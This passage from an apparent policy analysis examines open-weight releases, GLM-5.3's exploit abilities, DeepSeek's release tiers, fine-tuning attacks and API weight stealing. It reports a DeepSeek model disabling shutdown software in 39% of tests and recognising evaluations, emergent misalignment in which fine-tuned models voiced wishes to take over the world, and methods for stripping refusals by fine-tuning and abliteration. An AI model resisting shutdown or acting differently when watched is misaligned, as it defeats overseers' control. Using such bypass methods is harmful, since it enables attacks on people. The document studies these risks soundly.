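The retrained gpt-oss was closer to OpenAI's High threshold for biology than it might seem. It was about level with o3 on SecureBio's tests, and in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The team may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their datasets were small, their software tools were simple, and their cybersecurity examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

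The argument from marginal risk has the opposite bias, which is the safer one when deciding whether to release a model. The team did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become and probably overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added.

The general form of the marginal argument is:

1. People can already get models that are nearly as dangerous as the new one, and nobody can withdraw them.
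2. The new model therefore adds little to the harm that people can do.
3. The benefits of publishing it outweigh that small addition.

The US government used similar reasoning in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, weighed the marginal risks and benefits of open-weight models. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that point, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

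The second premise may not follow from the first, even when the test scores are accurate. Two models may score the same while one is much easier to retrain or cheaper to run, and the cheaper one gives more people the same ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated scores as the only factor that mattered.

A more serious problem arises when several developers use the argument in turn. Suppose that a score of 60 on some test means a model gives attackers serious help, and the best open-weight model scores 50. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring two points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added only two points, but the fifth model reaches 60. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well. A limit of two points per release would allow all five models, while a fixed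 ceiling below 60 would stop the last one.

The fifth developer could reply that withholding its weights would achieve little, since the model that scores 58 is already public and somebody else will soon reach 60. That may well be true for any one developer, but each one that publishes for this reason gives the next a stronger case for doing the same. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* made a similar point in December 2025, after DeepSeek published the weights of its v3.2 model without reporting any safety tests. Transformer thought the model was probably not dangerous, but worried that American companies would use such releases as an excuse to cut corners on safety.

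The new model may also add little because a closed one already has the same ability, but a host can restrict a closed model. Such restrictions keep an ability out of general circulation only until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a similar lag in what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. The model's overall abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

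### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, and said it would delay the public release of the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained this ability by having the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. During the delay, the company gave selected security partners access while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

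The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that those safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

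Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. It had some evidence of the benefit, though the figures are its own. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. When Z.ai announced the model, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the others confidential while it notified the projects. Two weeks is a short time for volunteers to repair that many flaws.

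How Z.ai built GLM-5.3 also matters for OpenAI's test. My Big Plunge reports that Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and expanded only the training that follows pretraining. The score on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so a well-funded group with equally good methods could in principle have made the same improvement without Z.ai. A year earlier, OpenAI's extra cyber training had barely improved gpt-oss. The result of a worst-case test therefore depends on the training methods available at the time, but published weights will still be available when those methods improve.

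### Anthropic's September report

On 29 September Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It claimed that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws, without human help, and that Z.ai had significantly increased what malicious actors could do by releasing the model without meaningful safeguards. It also acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the same abilities.

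Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from comparisons with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected organisations in the spring. The figures are from Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. In 410 attempts at exploiting flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Z.ai's much higher ExploitBench score presumably measures something else. On Anthropic's internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in only four of 100 randomly selected tasks, but GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

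Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. Attackers can also use known flaws, because many users are slow to install updates. In another test, the researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

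The first claim is well supported. Z.ai itself had warned about the model's abilities, and Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, in a separate assessment on 17 September, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. But the tests do not establish what a novice could do with it, because the 20-minute result came from people who knew what to ask for.

For the second claim, Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways of bypassing GLM-5.3's refusals in simulated attacks. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time, while none worked against safeguarded Claude models. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker faces, but not of how well each company trains its models, because Anthropic hosts Claude and can surround it with external safeguards, which Z.ai cannot do for a downloaded model. The researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by abliteration, the automated method described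 in the previous section, and the model kept most of its normal abilities. The same would probably be true of any open-weight model with ordinary safety training, as it was of gpt-oss. Better training by Z.ai would have made careless misuse harder but would not have stopped anyone willing to alter the weights.

The third claim is about marginal risk, and it is the hardest to prove. GLM-5.3 completed tasks that its predecessor could not, so it was more than a small step for open-weight models. Hackers also use such models. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. But neither fact shows how many attacks succeed only because GLM-5.3 is public, or how many its users prevent by finding flaws before attackers do.

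### Replies and commercial interests

Critics have mostly questioned Anthropic's motives. In early autumn, Beijing accused the company of alarmism intended to push Chinese firms out of the AI race, according to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, points to Anthropic's planned stock market listing and to the computing power needed to run GLM-5.3.

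The computing power needed to run the full model does limit who can misuse it at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which at one byte each take up 320 gigabytes, the memory of four Nvidia H100 processors. Few hobbyists own that much hardware, but a criminal group could rent it. And the Chrome exploit came from the smaller Flash version.

Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells access to closed models, and a free model that is nearly as capable threatens its prices. Transformer reported in December 2025 that the company was starting to prepare for a stock market listing. OpenAI also earns its money mainly from closed models, although it had published gpt-oss. Its president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with leading cyber skills three days after Z.ai's announcement.

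Z.ai also has a clear commercial interest in publishing weights. Publishing free weights promotes the API and coding products it sells, and a reputation for matching Anthropic helps it attract customers and investors. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares had risen more than 2,000% by late June, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Much of investors' enthusiasm was about GLM-5.2, and the shares fell 3.6% on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

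None of this shows that either company's measurements are wrong, but it makes CAISI's assessment more valuable than theirs, since CAISI has no model to sell. CAISI is an American government body, though, so it is not neutral in a dispute between American and Chinese companies.

### Chinese developers start to hold back

In the autumn of 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading". That wording could cover hosted services as well as downloads. A Chinese laboratory that publishes weights for anyone to download would have reason to worry about either restriction.

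Several companies had begun to restrict their releases. Alibaba introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before release, and Moonshot made similar reductions to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these changes to the government's proposal. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, because customers who cannot download a model have to pay to use a hosted version.

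Reducing a model's offensive skills lets a developer keep publishing weights while giving attackers less to recover. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Beijing safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but not perfect. Removing it without harming defenders is also difficult, because they need to understand attacks to prevent them.

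DeepSeek went further and wrote rules for future releases. On 3 December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* that the company had published a "Summary of DeepSeek's AI Systemic Risk Management Policy" (title translated) on its transparency page. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. It sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with other developers' models.

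| Tier | The model's ability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek must compare the risks with its red lines, apply strict safeguards, test the model without guardrails and give explicit approval; it also considers releasing in stages |
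| L3 | At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek may not publish unless it can show, and record internally, an adequate safety margin below its red lines |

DeepSeek makes the comparison separately for each of the four risks, so a model can be unremarkable overall and still reach L3 for cyberattacks. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), permission to offer a model through the website or API does not include permission to publish its weights. According to Inc. Russia, an internal ethics committee must approve the release at L2. If a model at L3 lacks the required margin, DeepSeek can postpone the release, substitute another version or restrict some of the model's abilities. The policy does not withdraw any existing model or specify a future one that will be closed.

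The policy resembles the targeted controls that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he prefers. Under it, a model that leads the world in mathematics but is harmless in all four areas could still be open-weight. But GLM-5.3 would probably have reached at least L2 for cyberattacks, and perhaps L3, since Axios reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym.

However, DeepSeek defines its tiers by what its competitors have done, so its rules include the problem of the rising baseline. Suppose it finishes a model in January that equals the best closed model at hacking. The model is at L3, so DeepSeek withholds the weights. By May the closed models have improved, and the same model is at L2. If another company then publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's falls to L1. It is no safer than it was in January, although defenders have had some months to prepare. That time is useful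 if programmers can repair the flaws the model would find, but much less useful if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The red lines are supposed to set a limit that does not move in this way, at least for L2 and L3. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, on the Bulgarian site Actualno, DeepSeek admits that they rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing. The company also judges its own safety margin and records it internally, so outsiders have to trust the result. OpenAI also chose its own test for gpt-oss, but it published enough detail for others to criticise it.

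Exame reports that DeepSeek will switch off the protections of its online service when it tests models it may release for download. This is sensible but weaker than OpenAI's test. OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss, as an attacker could, and this made a considerable difference in biology.

Even so, written rules are a large change for an industry that has published few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6% (about 31) of the 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers, according to Actualno.

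### Irreversibility

The argument for caution is that no test finds everything a model can do, and a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing the weights cannot recall them. On this view, developers should host a powerful model first, which leaves them free to publish the weights later if they learn enough to decide it is safe.

Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually took it down, but copies still circulate widely. Critics can reply that some uncertainty will always remain, so a developer could use this argument to justify never publishing anything. This is a good objection to waiting indefinitely, but not to a delay with a fixed purpose. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in the spring, and the organisations with access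 used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 gave the public similar abilities. Z.ai's two-week delay served the same purpose but gave defenders much less time.

Waiting also harms people who would use the model well, and a host's power to withdraw a model does not always benefit them. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide after Washington decided to block foreign access to it, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. A hospital or company that had built its software around Fable 5 would have lost it through no fault of its own, which could not have happened with a downloaded model.

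### Concentration of power

That episode supports one of the main arguments for open weights. If powerful AI becomes important to every economy, a few companies and their governments could decide who may use it and on what terms. Published weights give everyone else a copy that those companies cannot switch off. The title of a July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, links open weights to national competition, and the same concern is stronger for countries without a leading developer of their own.

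The first premise is hard to deny after the Fable 5 suspension. The second is only partly true. A copy is of little use without the hardware to run it, and many universities and small companies can't afford the costs that Solaiman and colleagues calculated for Llama 3.1 405B. They can rent hardware or pay one of several companies to host an open-weight model, so they have a choice of supplier. But they still depend on a developer to publish the next version. Alibaba, for example, withheld the weights of its newest flagship. Its users can continue to use the old model, but it becomes less competitive as closed models improve.

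Publishing also gives the same power to people who will abuse it. For cyberattacks, the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a shared tool. Z.ai is right that giving only large organisations access to the best model serves small security teams poorly. A company could partly address this by approving many more defenders, including volunteers who maintain open-source software, without giving the weights to everyone. The company would still choose who gets access, which is what people who worry about concentrated power object to. However, as Shevlane argued, open release does not give the public a say in how others use the technology either.

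### Wide scrutiny

Supporters of open weights also argue that many independent researchers will find faults the developer missed, and that fixing these faults will make everyone safer. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek's policy recognises the value of open weights for research and independent safety checks. The research on refusal in the previous section is good evidence that independent researchers will find such faults, since it depended on models whose weights anyone could study.

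The second part is weaker because a repair to an open-weight model reaches only those who install it, and someone who wants the fault will keep the old copy. Publishing weights also does not ensure that anybody tests them before they spread. Outside researchers could inspect DeepSeek v3.2 from the day it was released, but by then it was too late for them to stop any dangerous ability from getting out.

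Any outside group with an API account can find some of a model's safety problems, whether or not its weights are public. In October 2026, Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that when the model was warned of an imminent shutdown, in 39% of tests it disabled software intended to shut it down. This fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

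But Fangcun also found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. Asking more questions through the same API might not show whether it does, because the model could recognise those as tests too. Researchers who could alter its activations might be able to suppress that recognition and repeat the shutdown tests.

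## Changing a model through a fine-tuning service

A developer that doesn't release a model's weights can still let customers change the model by doing the training for them. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service send in examples of the answers they want, and the host trains a private version of the model on its own computers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, recommends this for routine tasks such as translation or producing text in a fixed format. Safety researchers have used the same service to study how training on bad examples affects a closed model.

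### How the service works

The customer writes a file in which each line pairs a sample prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. The customer uploads the file, chooses a model and starts a training job, which takes minutes or hours. OpenAI then supplies an identifier for the new private variant, which the customer uses to send requests to the variant through the API.

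A host can check the examples before training and the variant afterwards. In March 2025, according to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure cloud service automatically screened uploaded examples. If it found harmful content above a set severity, it stopped the job and told the customer which categories of harm it had detected, such as violence or self-harm. When a job succeeded, Azure tested the new variant for harmful answers before the customer could deploy it.

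The customer never receives the weights and sees only the change in the model's answers. The host keeps the original model and the variant, and can delete the variant at any time.

### Removing refusals through the service

OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. By October, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) had shown that customers could use the service to remove most of the model's refusals. The researchers tested the model on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers calculated the share that scored 5.

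Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers raised its share of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%, and cost less than $0.20. Using 100 examples raised the share to 91.8%. The same ten examples raised the share for the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, whose weights the researchers had, from 0.3% to 50%. Keeping GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights secret therefore did not make its refusals harder to remove.

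Harmless examples also weakened the refusals, though less. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. A similar collection, Dolly, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose some of its safety training, or that training it to be useful conflicts with training it to refuse.

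These figures describe the service in 2023. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and warned that screening the training data might not be enough. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) also notes that a misaligned variant can be hard to detect from the data alone.

Qi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open-weight ones. This is right about refusals but leaves out how people can use the model after retraining it. Someone who retrains GPT-3.5 Turbo still has to send every harmful request to OpenAI's computers, whereas they could retrain a downloaded Llama model and use it in private for as long as they liked.

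### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) also used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. The surprise was that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because none of these views appeared in the training data.

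The Decoder reports that Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said the variant gave such answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Another variant, trained on only 500 distinct examples, showed little misalignment.

Two controls helped narrow down the cause. When the researchers kept the same requests but answered them with secure code, the variant showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on programming was not enough to produce it. The variant also showed none when they kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for educational purposes. This suggests that the misalignment came from training the model to give insecure code to users who had not asked for it.

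The 20% figure overstates how often the variant misbehaved, because it comes from eight questions that the researchers selected for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with six tests they chose and found more misalignment on all of them. The largest rise was 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception.

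Other outsiders repeated the experiment through the API and disagreed about what it meant. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning had broken the controls that developers add to a text predictor, so the model reverted to its default behaviour of writing whatever its source material contained. On this view, the variant had not acquired bad goals.

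### Questions that needed more than the service

Anyone with an OpenAI account and some money could check whether the effect was real, but finding out why it happened usually required more access than OpenAI's customers had.

| Question | What a researcher needs | What OpenAI's service provides |
|---|---|---|
| Does GPT-4o become misaligned? | Fine-tuning, and the variant's answers | Both |
| Does a model without safety training also become misaligned? | A version that never had it | Nothing |
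| When during training does misalignment begin? | Copies saved along the way | One copy per pass through the data, for the last three passes |
| What changes inside the model? | Activations before and after fine-tuning | Nothing |
| Which questions will be affected? | Activations before fine-tuning | Nothing |

OpenAI's own researchers had all of this for GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set caused broad misalignment, and more than insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, one variant trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

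They also tested part of the "unfiltered" explanation on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version. If emergent misalignment were just the loss of refusal training, a model that never had that training should have changed much less. But OpenAI had trained this version to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have damaged that training instead.

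Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This separate network breaks activations down into many features. Each feature is a direction, like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in open-weight models. From 2.1 million features, the team selected the 1,000 that had become most active after fine-tuning and steered the model with each one. They identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

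The most powerful of the ten features, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned variants suppressed them. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them bad. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a bad character because a stronger bad character makes those answers more likely, and the model also picks up the character's other habits. This would also explain the result of the control with educational requests, since a good teacher might write insecure code for a student who asked for it.

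Wang and colleagues found further support when they trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They rewarded it for giving bad answers without showing it any. A reward carries much less information than thousands of written examples, yet the model became misaligned in several subjects. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

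OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identified features that appear to protect against the effect. Strengthening them made misaligned variants behave better, but weakening many of them did little to worsen the original model's behavior. Losing good features therefore does not seem to explain emergent misalignment unless bad ones are also strengthened.

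Outsiders cannot check these claims on GPT-4o, but they can look for the same pattern in models they can download. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and characters that people use to trick models into misbehaving, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. These results are better evidence for the persona explanation than another OpenAI study would have been. The researchers also searched a million documents from a public pretraining corpus for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories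 about villains and domination.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, running the comparison twice per model. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies both times. Three others were significantly more misaligned only once. Two of those three were base models without chat or safety training, which is some further evidence against the "unfiltered" view.

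Emergent misalignment is probably more common than this suggests, because training on insecure code seems to be a weak way to cause it. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training it on medical data. Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and colleagues (2025), who got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with only 14 billion weights.

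Schreiber and Goldstein also saved a copy of each open-weight model every five steps to see when misalignment began. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

Schreiber and Goldstein could not get copies of GPT-4o from partway through training, because the standard experiment makes one pass through the data and OpenAI saves a copy only at the end of each pass. Instead, they made each training step smaller, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A host could support this kind of research without revealing any weights by saving a few more copies during training.

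Early stopping may work partly because it keeps the model from fully learning the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. They also found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. Only the host, not the customer, could compute such a prediction for a customer's job.

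### The host's options and their costs to researchers

Stricter screening would stop some harmful fine-tuning jobs, but also some research. Researchers could fine-tune GPT-4o on insecure code because OpenAI's service accepted their 6,000 examples of flawed code. A screen that recognised the flaws and rejected the file would have prevented the discovery. Screening also requires customers to let the host inspect their data, which Qi and colleagues note raises privacy and intellectual property problems.

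The host can also change the training itself. Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour into their 100 harmful ones, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Kaczér and colleagues compared five newer approaches on open-weight models. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour largely prevented emergent misalignment, but the model had trouble learning an arithmetic task unlike anything it normally did. Mixing in safe examples that a misaligned model predicts much less well than an aligned one gave the best overall results.

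A compulsory defence of this kind would suit most businesses, but researchers studying emergent misalignment need models that have it. Three of the approaches also interfered with learning narrow misalignment, such as writing insecure code. A host could let approved researchers switch the defence off.

Testing the finished variant places little burden on ordinary customers, but it can mean that the host refuses to serve the model a researcher set out to create. The test also gives the host less assurance than one might hope. OpenAI's team reported that training on about 120 examples of secure code cut a misaligned GPT-4o variant's misalignment score to 0.1%. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) later fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The resulting variant gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still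 gave a substantial number on two of the test's eight questions when they followed a system prompt about coding. OpenAI's fix may therefore be less complete than its score suggests.

A host can supplement such tests by examining the variant's internal activations. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the standard test still detected no misalignment. They caution that this was an easy case, because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

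Even without access to activations, a researcher who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words can detect a shift that a small sample of answers might miss. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three variants that gave misaligned answers between 27% and 35% of the time. It measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of a fixed misaligned answer compared with an aligned one. Each variant had shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of the ten answer pairs held out for checking.

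A host that monitors how customers use a variant can wait for signs of misuse instead of guessing a customer's intentions from a training file. But a safety researcher who asks a misaligned model hundreds of alarming questions looks much like a criminal. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes in July 2025 that gave safety researchers free API credit, typically up to about $1,000. The credit did not exempt researchers from the standard usage policies. Monitoring also lets a company watch unpublished research that may embarrass it.

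Vetting customers could solve some of these problems. A host that knows who a researcher is can accept her flawed code, turn off its defences and ignore her alarming questions. Shevlane proposed in 2022 that developers vet each change an outsider wants to make, but such vetting works better for planned research than for unexpected discoveries. Before 2025, an applicant who wanted to train GPT-4o to give people insecure code could not have promised to discover emergent misalignment, and a cautious reviewer might have turned her down. Vetting also favours people with well-known employers and lets a company choose its own critics. Having an independent body approve applicants would reduce that last problem if the company had to accept its decisions.

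Closing the service removes the risk from customers' variants altogether, and the research with it.

### What the companies offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. On 2 July, OpenAI also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. These rules select customers by how recently they used the service, regardless of their identity or intentions. They therefore exclude a safety researcher who first sought access in June but allow a careless company that still uses its fine-tuned model to train another.

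OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned variant when it retires the underlying model, and it has announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions will shut down on 14 January 2027. Someone who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will normally be able to use the result for about a week. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's developer forum, one customer asked whether the money spent on a variant of GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted.

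OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice, so the notice is not evidence that the company found fine-tuning too dangerous to offer. The service already lagged behind OpenAI's other products. By June 2026, its guide listed only GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions for supervised fine-tuning. Outsiders could not use the service to test whether the GPT-5 or GPT-6 models become misaligned in the same way, and GPT-4o, the subject of the original experiment, was no longer listed.

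After OpenAI's announcement, Google still offered business customers fine-tuning for Gemini through its Vertex AI platform, and Anthropic offered it for Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, according to Tessl. Tessl is a secondary source and sells tools for software developers. Either company may still refuse a safety researcher's deliberately harmful data. Researchers who want to retrain a Google model without asking permission can download one of its Gemma models, though these are less capable than Gemini. Anthropic had no equivalent open-weight model in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison.

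Researchers can keep studying emergent misalignment on open-weight models, and anyone with enough hardware will be able to repeat Schreiber and Goldstein's work on DeepSeek-V3.1 as long as copies of the model exist. Soon only OpenAI will be able to repeat the experiments on GPT-4o.

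## What an API reveals about the weights behind it

A model's API outputs can reveal some of its weights even when the host keeps the weight files secret. In 2024, researchers recovered a whole layer of two closed OpenAI models by sending requests through the company's ordinary API. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to prevent this or make it more expensive.

### From scores to the width of a model

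To choose the next word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The last layer computes the scores by multiplying the final activations by a grid of weights: z = Wh. Here z is the list of scores, h is the list of d final activations, and W has d columns and one row for every word in the vocabulary.

The model's width, d, is much smaller than its vocabulary. The smallest LLaMA model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 words and pieces of words. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this difference to work out d, and then most of the information in W.

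Suppose a model has five words and a width of two.

| Word | Row of W | Score on prompt A, h = (2, 1) | Score on prompt B, h = (1, 3) | Score on prompt C, h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

An outsider who sees the scores but not W or h can still notice that every score on prompt C is twice the score on A, minus the score on B. The scores on a fourth prompt would also be a combination of those on A and B, because any pair of activations is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3). The rank is the largest number of score lists of which none is a combination of the others. Here it is 2, so the outsider learns that d is 2. The rank cannot exceed d, and it equals d if the prompts are varied enough and W has no redundant columns.

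The scores on A and B also partly reveal W. Side by side, they form a grid with the rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4), (5, 5) and (1, −2), which is W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two grid. The scores can't determine W exactly, because a model with a different W and a compensating change to h would produce the same scores. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains that most current models fix the length of h, which narrows the uncertainty to a rotation.

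Rounding errors make the lists from a real model slightly irregular, so Carlini and colleagues counted only the directions in which the scores varied substantially. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model of width 2,048, the count stopped rising once they had sent about 2,048 prompts. They tested six open-weight models and got the width right to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

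### Getting the scores out of an API

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely words. It also let customers add a number, called the "logit bias", to the scores of words they chose, for instance to restrict the model to a fixed set of answers.

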